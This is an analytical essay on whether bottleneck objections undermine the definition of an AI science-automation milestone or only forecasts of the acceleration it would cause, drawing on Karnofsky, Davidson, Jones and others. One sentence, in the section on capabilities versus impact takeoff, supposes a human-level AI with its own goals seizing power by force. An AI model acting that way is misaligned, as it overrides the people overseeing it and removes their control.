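# Bottleneck objections to automated science: do they undermine the milestone, or only forecasts of the acceleration it would cause?

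## Automated science as a forecasting milestone, and what a bottleneck is

A science-automation milestone is the point at which AI systems can do the work needed to advance science and technology. Many forecasts of how AI will change the world try to predict when that point will arrive, because the forecasters expect research to go much faster once machines can do it, and the economy to speed up as a result. Critics reply that much of research is not thinking. Cells need time to grow, instruments have waiting lists, and approvals take months, no matter how clever the scientist is. The two sides disagree about whether these delays undermine the milestone itself or only the acceleration that forecasters expect to follow it.

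### What a milestone is for

A timeline forecast gives a date for some event, called the milestone, or a probability that it will happen by a certain date. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of "transformative AI" at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Readers need to know what would count as transformative AI to make use of those numbers.

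Karnofsky also needed a fixed event to combine very different kinds of evidence. *AI Timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021) drew on a survey of AI researchers, which implied roughly a 20% chance by 2036, and on an estimate of what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain, which implied a chance of more than 10% by the same year. A third estimate, based almost entirely on how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much effort they had put in, gave 8%. The survey had asked about human-level machine intelligence, a somewhat different event. Karnofsky used it anyway, reasoning that a human-level machine would be at least as capable as the systems in question, so the survey's figure should if anything be too low.

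The forecast date for a milestone can depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. For example, the automation of AI research could mean the point when AI systems working alone would make some progress, or the point when removing the human researchers would speed progress up. Cotra guesses that these are about three years apart.

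The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), but several forecasters now avoid the term. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By the start of 2026, people were arguing over whether an existing model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, already met that definition. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the term "practically begs to be watered down". In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thought the argument unproductive and proposed a different milestone.

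Karnofsky's earlier complaint was nearly the reverse. He thought the concept of AGI requires too much, since a machine could change the world without having every human ability. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, preferred the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that read the scientific literature, came up with hypotheses and designed experiments might qualify even if it were bad at much else. But the term is broad. Surveillance technology could qualify under Karnofsky's fuller definition, and so could software that did most of the world's jobs. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, counted this breadth as both a strength and a limitation. Transformative AI is also an awkward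 milestone to forecast because it is defined by its effect, and nobody can tell by examining a machine whether the effect will come.

A test score is much easier to check, but a model can reach it while little else changes. Hundreds of experts put a good deal of work into OpenAI's GDPval, a test of realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it shortly after the test's release, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted.

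Automated research seemed to avoid these difficulties. It describes something machines can do, leaves out the many human abilities that research does not require, and would plainly matter if it happened. Forecasters and companies now use versions of it as a working target, mostly limited to AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system for well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described the later system as one that would be able to set its own research questions. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as a median date for the full automation of AI research and development. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive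 easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of that happening by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%.

### PASTA

The most influential statement of the milestone covers all of science and technology. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, called it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), meaning AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" progress in science and technology. Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI had already included, as one of several routes, AI that could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists without help. In 2021 Karnofsky made that route the thing to forecast, partly to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI.

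PASTA may be one system or a collection of systems that do the job between them. Karnofsky first imagines training a single AI on a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", in which the moves include downloading papers, writing instructions for new experiments and designing manufacturing processes, and a panel of human judges rates how much each player is helping. Karnofsky calls this wildly impractical and thinks developers are more likely to train separate AIs for separate roles. Some would write papers, some would critique blueprints, and manager AIs would assign the work. Others would check papers for errors or originality, and their verdicts could be used to train the writing AIs cheaply. Each kind of system could have its own customers and revenue, and at some point the whole set would be able to do everything in research that used to require a person. The milestone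 could therefore arrive gradually, as new systems fill the remaining gaps, and people might argue afterwards about when it happened.

The reason this should cause an explosion of progress, and not just a useful increase, comes from an argument Karnofsky had made a few weeks earlier without involving AI. *The Duplicator* (Karnofsky, 2021) borrowed a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people, and asked what it would do to the economy. In standard economic models, output depends on labour, on capital (machines, energy and so on) and on productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital can make. People supply labour, and they also have ideas that raise productivity. If higher output then leads to more people, they have more ideas, which raise output further, and the process feeds itself.

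The essay illustrates this with a small example. One hundred people make 100 units of goods, and every ten units are enough to make one more copy of a person. The hundred people also have five ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. The next year, 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units, which is enough to make more copies than the year before, and the copies have ideas too. Growth is slow at first, but eventually the numbers become too large for the spreadsheet. If the population instead grows at a steady exponential rate, the spreadsheet can handle about a thousand years of growth.

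According to Karnofsky, something like this loop operated for most of history and broke in the last few centuries, when richer people began to have fewer children. More output stopped producing more minds, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. Karnofsky acknowledges that economists dispute whether the historical record fits this story, and notes that ideas may get harder to find, in which case the number of minds has to grow faster than the difficulty does.

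PASTA would restart the loop with AI systems in place of people. The systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds and work on better and cheaper ways to make more of themselves. Karnofsky argues that today's computers do not set off the same process because they cannot do everything needed to come up with new ideas. In his view, innovation therefore "is ultimately bottlenecked by humans", whose numbers grow slowly.

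So the case for PASTA is itself an argument that innovation has a bottleneck, the scarcity of human minds, which PASTA would remove. This leaves open what would become scarce next. In the spreadsheet, an idea raises output the following year, no matter how long it would take to test.

### From automated research to economic growth

The argument that the milestone would transform the world has four steps: AI systems become able to automate science, research speeds up, technology improves as the results come in, and the economy grows faster.

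Only the first step is about what AI systems can do. The others depend on laboratories, companies, regulators and customers, and Karnofsky did not assume they would follow automatically. In the 2016 essay, he gave a rough definition of transformative AI based on its effects and a more detailed one that relied on abilities, and noted that neither strictly implies the other. He thought AI that met the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one, and that AI able to do the work of scientists would "likely" greatly speed up research.

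The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than two centuries. The last step predicts the largest change, since Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, writes that PASTA would imply a much faster rate, "possibly 100% per year or above". He grants that a sceptic can reasonably object that the world does not change that fast, but answers that growth has mostly been accelerating over thousands of years.

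The interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’* describes one camp that expects slower change and another that expects faster change. The slower camp observes that new technologies have sustained growth without accelerating it, and that things always turn out harder than people think. The faster camp says that growth of 2% a year is itself historically unusual, since the rate in 3000 BC was about 0.1%. It also complains that the slower camp never really accepts the premise that machines could automate everything.

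### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is a part of a process that limits the speed of the whole, however fast the other parts become. For example, scientists might spend 60 days of a 100-day laboratory project reading, planning, analysing data and writing, and the other 40 waiting for cells to grow. If an AI system did the scientists' work ten times as fast, those 60 days would shrink to 6 and the project would take 46. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take 40 days, so speeding up that work alone can never make the project more than two and a half times as fast.

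Before the AI system arrived, thinking took longer than waiting, so halving the thinking time would have saved more than halving the wait. Afterwards, the wait is almost all that remains. A step that nobody much minded can become the bottleneck because everything around it has sped up.

The 100-day project is a simplification. Real scientists think while their cells grow, and a better plan might need fewer rounds of cells. But the waiting is real, and optimists about AI accept this too. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts enormous gains in biology from AI. But he writes that growing cells can take days or even weeks "with no obvious way to speed it up", that animal experiments can take months, and that experiments on people often take years. He compares the situation to an air force that has run out of planes,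 where hiring more pilots does not help much. The problem also arises outside biology. OpenAI warns that its own research has "many potential bottlenecks", including computing power, and that overall progress will probably not keep up with its figures for how much work its AI agents are doing.

The everyday form of the bottleneck objection is that thinking was never what held science up, so a machine that thinks faster will not make science much faster, and the phrase "automating science" overstates what such a machine can do. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman (2026) lists many other sources of delay. A grant, if awarded, takes 12 to 18 months from submission. Mouse colonies take many months to breed, and some disease models give no useful reading until the animals are old. Shared instruments have queues. Ethics boards, biosafety committees and university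 lawyers each work at their own pace. Blekhman points out that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. In the 100-day project, thinking takes up 60% of the time, and the same reasoning allows AI to save more than half. Blekhman's strongest evidence is the company Capable, which announced a laboratory that could go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules, drug design, was AI in Blekhman's sense. Blekhman credits the speed to an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. This supports the claim that the laboratory was the slow part, but it also suggests that people with enough money and determination can make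 it much faster. Blekhman concludes that universities and funders should try.

Medicine has the harder cases. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026), a geneticist by training who campaigns for faster trials, responds to Amodei's remark that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo argues that a drug's chance of success and the time it takes to test it are separate matters. For example, osteoporosis researchers have an unusually good animal model, a rat that predicts well how patients will respond, and about 84% of late-stage trials succeed, against an average of about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and wait for enough of them to break a bone, at a cost of $500 million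 to $1 billion.

Some of that delay comes from the disease and some from the rules about what counts as proof, which Teslo wants regulators to change. But Teslo doubts that AI can avoid the trials by predicting their results, because it would first need plentiful data from human patients, and those data come from trials. Better models therefore need more trials. Like Karnofsky's, this process feeds itself, but it moves, in Teslo's words, "only as fast as its slowest component", which here is the trials.

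## The two claims inside the bottleneck objection

People who accept what Blekhman and Teslo report about slow laboratories and trials can draw different conclusions from it. The definition objection is that "automating science" does not clearly describe anything a machine could do. The prediction objection is that the description is clear enough, but a machine that fitted it would not speed science up much. Critics often switch between the two because a remark such as "science is more than thinking" can express either.

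### The definition objection

Set out as an argument, the definition objection runs as follows.

1. A science-automation milestone names an ability, something that AI systems either have or lack.
2. Advancing science takes more than thinking. Someone has to run experiments, operate equipment, obtain permission and convince other scientists that the results are right.
3. Some of this cannot be an ability of a machine, because whether it happens depends on other people or on the physical world.
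4. Therefore no ability corresponds to "automating science", and a forecast of when AI will have it is a forecast of nothing in particular.

The objection depends mostly on premise 3. Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* supports this premise by treating science as a social practice. On this view, peer review, replication and debate "aren't inefficiencies to be optimized away", because they are how scientists decide what to certify as true. If doing science includes winning the agreement of a community, then an AI system could not do all of it alone, however capable it was.

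Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, raise a different difficulty. They think that moving from powerful tools to autonomous scientists is a conceptual problem as well as a technical one, because someone would have to translate aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise into objectives that a computer can work with. But they propose a research programme to do this, so they evidently think the concept of an autonomous scientist can be made clear.

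Refuting the definition objection would require a definition that covers the experimental and institutional work, and that people with opposite views about AI would apply to the same system with the same result. No existing system has to meet it. Part of such a definition already exists. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a survey of machines built to automate science, requires them to originate hypotheses, deduce the consequences, design and execute experiments, interpret the results and revise their beliefs. According to the survey, a machine called Adam was the first to make new discoveries through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment, so a machine can at least run an experiment.

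A much more pessimistic paper is just as awkward for the objection. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that today's systems fall short because of how developers train and deploy them, and that greater scale will not fix this. It calls a system a "co-scientist" if people keep at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, physically carrying out the experiments and interpreting the results. Concluding that a system lacks autonomy in this sense requires some idea of what having it would involve. However, the four jobs do not include obtaining approval or winning the agreement of other scientists, so premise 3 remains plausible for that part of the work.

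### The prediction objection

The prediction objection needs different premises.

1. Forecasters care about the milestone because they expect research to go much faster once AI systems reach it.
2. Research includes steps that take the same time whoever does the work. Cells have to grow, and patients have to get better or worse.
3. These steps take up much of the time, and extra thinking cannot replace them.
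4. Therefore research would not go much faster after the milestone, even if AI systems could do everything its definition requires.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim that can hold in some fields and not others. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests that perhaps 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics is deep thinking and routine mathematical labour. If AI removed all of that, a project would take a tenth of the time. The 90% is a guess, and Duraisamy adds that the proportions might change once AI crosses some threshold. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) draws a similar contrast between fields in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He expects that a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly.

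The objection would fail if progress in a field with slow experiments became many times faster after AI took over the work, even though each experiment took as long as before. It would also fail if waiting turned out to be a small part of what holds most fields back. Rapid progress in mathematics would not refute it, since few critics apply it to mathematics.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) takes roughly that last position. It describes discovery as increasingly limited by a "cognitive bottleneck" of information processing, hypothesis generation, validation and synthesis. Validation does not obviously belong on that list, because even if checking a proof is only information processing, checking a hypothesis about a drug means giving the drug to something alive. The paper also calls for redesigning institutions around verification and accountability, which makes it hard to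 treat thinking as the only constraint.

### Bottlenecks as a reason for delay

These objections are often mixed with a third claim, that bottlenecks will delay the milestone. Blekhman separates two predictions that AI leaders keep making: that AI will dramatically raise the productivity of science, and that it will do so soon. A critic who disputes only the second prediction is making a claim about timing.

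Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), lists several bottlenecks of this kind. Chip production is hard to expand because the supply chain is complicated. New researchers can take years to become useful, especially in hardware. Doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles progress, because they duplicate each other's work. And AI research has to wait for people to do the tasks AI still cannot do.

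All of this could delay a science-automation milestone, but it is no reason to think the milestone is ill-defined, since an event has to be reasonably well defined before it can be late. A delay also doesn't imply that the milestone will accelerate science less than forecast. AI systems might take thirty years longer than expected to become able to do science, and then speed it up as much as Karnofsky predicted.

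A late arrival could even come with a more abrupt change. *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) points out that if the difficulty of building human-level AI is held fixed, a faster final rise in capabilities means a later arrival, because the weaker systems along the way did less to speed up AI development. If AI seems to be contributing little to research today, that may be a reason to expect the milestone later, but it is not much of a reason to expect a gradual transition.

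### Ability without acceleration, and acceleration without ability

A laboratory can be fully automated without working any faster. Suppose AI systems with robotic equipment replace everyone in the laboratory described earlier, where a 100-day project consists of 60 days of scientists' work and 40 days of waiting for cells to grow. The systems plan the experiments, handle the samples, order supplies, book the microscope, fill in the ethics forms and write the paper. Because they can do everything the staff did, the laboratory is fully automated on any definition based on the staff's work, however fast they work. At human speed, the project still takes 100 days, and even infinitely fast systems would need 40 days because the cells grow no faster.

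A whole field might speed up much more than a single project, because the laboratory could copy its automated staff and run fifty projects side by side. That would take fifty times the incubators and perhaps the animals and permits to match. Running projects in parallel would also help less where each experiment depends on the result of the last one, because the copies would have to wait for the same cells. This case therefore does not prove that full automation would fail to accelerate science, but it does show that the acceleration depends on facts about cells, incubators and the order of experiments, which no list of the AI systems' abilities would contain.

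A group that studies existing data has no cells to wait for. In a 100-day project, its members might spend 92 days cleaning the data, writing code and drafting the paper, and the other 8 deciding which question is worth asking and judging whether they can trust the answer. If AI systems learned to do the 92 days' work in 2 but remained bad at the rest, the project would take 10 days. Research would be ten times faster, but it would still stop immediately without people.

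PASTA has not arrived in this second case, because people are busy for eight days out of every ten and the word "essentially" in Karnofsky's definition allows only a small remainder of human work. Jones reaches a similar result with a formal model, in which a tenfold acceleration requires "substantial but not complete automation" of the research tasks that people do. A forecaster who watched only for the full milestone could miss the acceleration that would come before it.

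### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson drew the same distinction for the economy as a whole. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from significant to overwhelming, and Davidson argues that the term covers two processes that need not happen together. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how quickly their effect on the world grows, for example how quickly they go from adding about $5 trillion a year to world output to making the economy grow ten times as fast as before.

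His main measure of capabilities takeoff is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (roughly, the thinking part of all work) and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, with each task weighted by how much people earn from doing it. "Readily" means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable, and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. Whether they actually do it is a question about impact. This separates what AI could automate from what it does automate, though imperfectly, since profits and the time it takes to reorganise an office depend on companies as well as machines.

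In one of his examples, AI capabilities improve quickly, but regulation, worries about safety and other obstacles keep advanced AI out of most of the economy. If these obstacles ease gradually over several decades, the impact is slow. In the companion essay, Davidson gives rough numbers for a milder version. He expected about three years between the 20% and 100% levels of capability. If the AI reliably did what people wanted, he expected about ten years between its use in 20% of economic tasks and its use in more than 95%. He expected the slower adoption because new technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers would resist being replaced, and people would be wary of handing decisions to machines. He held this view only weakly.

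AI's impact can also jump without a matching jump in capability. Delays in adoption might shrink as AI becomes more advanced, so that the last systems spread much faster than earlier ones. A company might use its AI only for its own research until the systems were superhuman, then release them all at once. Such systems might also persuade regulators, in good faith, to let them cure diseases. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents AI from having almost any economic effect until a human-level AI with its own goals takes power by force.

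Even with no delays in adoption, output may not grow as fast as the amount of thinking. In Davidson's growth model, going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might increase the world's output by much less than a factor of two, because building a house still takes materials and machinery, no matter how good the design is.

Jones makes a related point about how people define advanced AI. Amodei defines "Powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Jones observes that this definition describes what would go into research. "Transformative AI" is defined by its outcome, which Jones takes to be a tenfold increase in the rate of progress on whatever one wants to improve, such as survival with a particular heart condition. In his model, whether Powerful AI leads to transformative AI depends heavily on how many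 research tasks the geniuses can take over. If too many tasks cannot be done on a computer, Powerful AI does not produce transformative AI, no matter how many geniuses there are.

AI companies' safety policies define the automation of AI research in both ways. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one threshold for AI whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a single threshold, which is reached if the models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

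OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also accepts either of two signs, a superhuman AI researcher (a "leading indicator") or a fivefold speed-up in producing new generations of models (a "lagging indicator"). Those labels suggest that the speed-up will follow the ability, and the prediction objection is a challenge to that inference.

### Whether either objection supports the other

A critic who argues that AI could do everything scientists do and still change little has already accepted that "everything scientists do" means something. This is in tension with the objection that the milestone is ill-defined. A critic can hold both objections only by arguing that the milestone is ill-defined and that it would predict little on any reasonable definition.

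Forecasters may have defined the milestone well even if reaching it would not bring the acceleration they expect. Similarly, a town can know exactly what it means for a new bridge to open and still be wrong in predicting that traffic will then ease. GPT-5.2's score on GDPval, for example, was clear enough, although little changed in the economy.

OpenAI's automated research intern is a closer example. The company's definition leaves open how much faster the research has to go. Fortune reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but this measures the work going in. A sceptic could accept that the intern exists and that the figure is accurate, and still doubt that discoveries were coming much faster.

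Milestones defined by outcome are an exception. If AI counts as transformative only when it transforms the world, then transformative AI has not arrived as long as the world stays the same. The forecast "if transformative AI arrives, the world will change" is then true by definition. Karnofsky needed a milestone defined by abilities, like PASTA, to make a prediction that could turn out wrong.

The forecast does depend on the milestone, because a forecast of the form "if M, then acceleration", where M is the milestone, needs a settled definition of M. Suppose that AI systems come to run nearly every experiment in some field, while people still choose what to fund and approve the protocols, and that the field's rate of progress barely changes. The critic says the forecast has failed. The forecaster replies that the milestone has not arrived yet, because people still do essential work. More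 facts about the field would not settle the dispute, because they disagree about what M means. If they had agreed on a definition beforehand, they could tell whether these facts count against the forecast or are irrelevant to it.

An earlier wording of Anthropic's threshold, which referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, had a version of this problem. Anthropic (2026) explained in its record of changes that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and revised the policy to make clear that it meant the rate of improvement. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies an overall measure of AI inputs and efficiency by 9, so doubling the rate of progress means multiplying it by about 81 in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because progress also depends on other things.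 If researchers became twice as productive in a year but the rate of progress rose by only a third, the old threshold would have been met if it referred to productivity, but not if it referred to the rate of improvement.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly objects that nobody has said how to measure the "generational improvement" in OpenAI's threshold or how long its "several months" are. It proposes instead a limit on the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time. That would be much easier to check, though like any test score it might predict little.

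A forecast can sometimes be tested even when its milestone is vaguely defined. A wide definition, which includes running experiments and obtaining approval, also requires all the thinking that a narrow definition requires. So if AI that met only the narrow definition made research ten times faster, we would not need to argue about the wide one. If research stayed slow even after AI met the widest definition anyone had proposed, the forecast would have failed under every definition. The choice of definition matters most when AI can do the thinking but people still run the laboratories and grant approval.

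## Whether automated science can be defined by the thinking it involves

A forecaster can try to avoid the definition objection by defining the milestone as AI that can do all the thinking in science. Slow-growing cells and queues for microscopes would then not affect the definition, because neither is thinking. But this helps only if "all the thinking in science" is clear and covers enough of science to be worth forecasting as automated science.

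Two people who know exactly what an AI system can do may still disagree about whether it can do the thinking in a biology laboratory. They can't tell whether the disagreement is real until they share a definition that specifies four things: which activities count, how much each one matters, whether the AI must work as cheaply and quickly as the staff, and what equipment and people it can call on. If they weight the activities differently, one may call the AI nearly there while the other calls it a beginner. Equipment and people matter because a system that can ask a technician to look down a microscope can do more than one that can't.

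Davidson's work on takeoff speeds largely settles whether automated science can be defined by the thinking it involves. He mainly studied the automation of work in general, but he used a parallel measure for research.

### Which activities count

The *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that "could in principle be done remotely or is done by the human brain". This covers office work and a good deal of manual work. Davidson's example is a plumber, whose cognitive tasks include taking in the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from one second to the next. The definition excludes only the body's part in carrying out the movements. A biologist who moves liquid between tubes is therefore doing a cognitive task when deciding which tube comes next and how hard to press the plunger.

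Because of the "or" in the definition, decisions the brain makes count even if they could hardly be made remotely. For example, a plumber could diagnose a leak over a video call, but could hardly decide over the phone how hard to turn each bolt.

METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests AI systems, has a comparable definition: AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. Its implications for the plumber, who makes most of those decisions during physical work, are less clear. But by including long projects, it covers something Davidson's definition could miss. He divides jobs into their smallest subtasks to avoid dealing with AI that can do part of a task. An AI might manage every step of a six-month project when given the steps one at a time, and still lose track of the project. A forecaster using Davidson's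 method would have to list keeping track of the project as a separate task to rule this out.

### How much each task counts

Anyone who says that AI can do half the thinking in a laboratory has to say how they measure thinking. Counting tasks doesn't work, because anyone can split one task into ten. Davidson weights each task by the share of people's total pay in 2020 that went to time spent on it.

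Suppose a laboratory has nine junior researchers, who earn $50,000 each, and a director, who earns $150,000. The juniors spend two-thirds of their time analysing data and one-third writing papers, and the director spends all day choosing experiments. Then AI takes over the analysis, and later the writing. Each time, the people it replaces keep their salaries and move to the remaining tasks, in equal numbers if more than one task remains.

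| Task | Pay at the start | Pay after AI takes over analysis | Pay after AI also takes over writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | $300,000 (50%) | $0 | $0 |
| Writing papers | $150,000 (25%) | $300,000 (50%) | $0 |
| Choosing experiments | $150,000 (25%) | $300,000 (50%) | $600,000 (100%) |

At the start, choosing experiments takes a tenth of the working hours but has a quarter of the weight, because the director's time costs more.

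With the starting weights, the AI can do 50% of the laboratory's thinking after the first change and 75% after the second. If the forecaster recalculated the weights after each change, the AI's share would fall back to zero every time, because people would have stopped doing whatever it could do. The share would stay at zero until the AI also learned to choose experiments. Davidson therefore fixes the weights in a particular year. He points out that tasks tend to become less important to the economy once machines can do them in bulk, as happened with growing food. Tasks that resist automation, such as those in healthcare and education, tend to become more important.

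When people move to other tasks, those tasks also become harder for AI to take over completely. At first, the laboratory's writing occupies the equivalent of three people. After AI takes over the analysis, it occupies six, so AI has to produce about twice as much writing to replace them all. The example assumes that junior analysts can start choosing experiments the next morning. Davidson (2023) makes the same assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* and lists it as a limitation. He thinks it matters more when AI takes over whole jobs than when it takes over parts of them.

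Fixed weights leave out tasks that appear later. For example, once AI analyses the data, someone may have to check its analysis. Nobody was paid to do that before, so it has a weight of zero, and AI could reach 100% while people were still checking its work. Davidson suggests treating a new task as a new use of an old one, so that checking an AI's analysis might be a form of checking a colleague's. He likes this answer but admits that the problem makes the percentage less useful and meaningful to him.

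The choice of year is a convention. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forum version of Davidson's summary, uses 2022 instead of 2020, which hardly matters. Using a year as early as 1700 would matter. Davidson considers the objection that machines have already automated more than 70% of the tasks people did in 1700. With weights from that year, present-day technology would look most of the way to full automation.

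Pay is also only a stand-in for what Davidson wants to measure. The weight of a research task depends on how much research output would rise if people did 1% more of it, so a rise of 0.25% means a weight of 25%. Pay matches this weight if the laboratory spends its money efficiently, which is a large assumption where graduate students do much of the work. The value of doing slightly more of a task can also be very different from the damage of not doing it at all. If nobody chose experiments, the laboratory would produce nothing, even though choosing them has a weight of only 25%. So an AI that could do only the other 75% of the thinking could not run any part of the laboratory by itself.

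### Cost, speed and help

Under Davidson's "readily" condition, switching a task to AI must be profitable and possible within a year. An AI that could interpret a laboratory's microscope images only after staff had spent three years relabelling the archive would not meet this condition.

"Profitable" is easier to apply to a drug company than to a university department that studies beetles, since the department makes no profit whether AI or staff do the research. A forecaster would have to use another test for the department, perhaps whether the AI costs less than the staff.

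Davidson mostly ignores the cost of running the AI. Using a standard estimate of how much computing a human brain does, he calculates that renting that much would cost about $10 an hour. He therefore expects AI to be cheaper than people by the time it can do their work. He allows that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, and that it would then make more sense to ask when automating the task becomes profitable. His summary lists cost as one of three weaknesses of the measure, along with the difficulty of measuring the percentage and the economy's lack of a fixed set of tasks.

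He also distinguishes AI that can perform a task from AI that can automate it. Automating a task requires enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, the AI systems together have to write more than a billion equally useful ones. This requirement sets a total output but no speed for any single piece of work, so a few fast systems or many slow ones could meet it. The difference could matter a lot in a laboratory, where the next experiment may have to wait for one particular analysis.

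The definition does not depend on what AI is permitted to do, because Davidson counts regulation as a limit on AI's impact, not on its capabilities. If the law required a human signature on every experimental protocol, an AI might still be able to do all the thinking involved.

What AI can readily do also depends on what organisations have already automated. Davidson concedes that automating one task can make related tasks easier to automate, because it standardises the work. An AI that could not readily plan experiments in a laboratory with handwritten notebooks might manage it in one where machines already record everything. The same system would then meet the definition only in the second laboratory. This is a problem for anyone who treats the milestone purely as a property of machines, though a forecaster could deal with it by specifying a typical laboratory.

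Davidson says least about what physical help the AI would have. He measures the total output of thinking by how many remote human workers it would take to add the same value, and remote workers usually have colleagues on site. In the plumber's case, a robot or a person with an earpiece could turn the wrench when the AI decides to turn it, and the definition does not specify which, or how skilled the helper has to be. This hardly matters for office work, but in a laboratory a clumsy robot could ruin an excellent AI's experiments, and a good technician could make up for a poor AI.

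### Skill, judgement and standing

A critic could accept some version of all these choices and still object that thinking can't be cleanly separated from the rest of science. On this view, some scientific work depends on skill that nobody can put into words, on a sense of what matters, or on standing with other people. A definition that ignores these would cover only the thinking that is easy to describe.

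*Automating the practice of science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, January 2025) explains why some scientific tasks are much harder to automate than others. Choosing a research question draws on colleagues' opinions, news articles and funding announcements, which a machine may not be able to obtain or rely on. Choosing an experiment can mean searching through an exponentially growing number of possible designs. Recording from inside a brain requires delicate handling, which is harder to automate than much of the reasoning. Choosing between scientific models can be a matter of personal preference, which gives a machine no clear goal.

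Only some of this supports the critic. The problem of delicate handling is partly a matter of physical skill, which a narrow definition deliberately excludes. The problem of searching may be serious, since Musslick and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that discovery in cognitive science may be computationally intractable even with unlimited data. But if no computation can find the true theory, human cognitive scientists presumably can't find it reliably either. They still do cognitive science, and an AI would only have to do what they do.

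Skill that nobody can put into words gives the critic a better argument. An experimenter lowering an electrode into a brain may know when to stop without being able to explain how. Davidson's definition counts that decision because the experimenter's brain makes it, so an AI that could not make it would fall short. The critic then has to show that machines cannot acquire such skills. The usual reason given is that nobody can program what nobody can explain. Musslick and colleagues answer that kind of reasoning by pointing out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and that language models write coherent text although scientists do not fully understand how people produce language.

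Musslick and colleagues illustrate judgement with Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin. Mould had contaminated one of Fleming's dishes, and instead of throwing the dish away, he noticed that the mould was killing the bacteria. Nobody had given him the goal of noticing this. Musslick and colleagues argue that people's judgements of novelty and impact are subjective and vary widely, which makes them hard to turn into an objective for a machine. They think this is one reason basic science is harder to automate than engineering, at least with current methods.

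However, people can often recognise success even when the goal is hard to state in advance. A funder could give an AI and a panel of biologists the same thousand unexpected results, ask each to pick ten to pursue, and see after some years which choices had led to discoveries. People would disagree about the value of many of these, but not about one as important as penicillin. Musslick and colleagues themselves call the future extent of automation "an open empirical question", which it could hardly be if there were no fact about what automating these tasks would mean.

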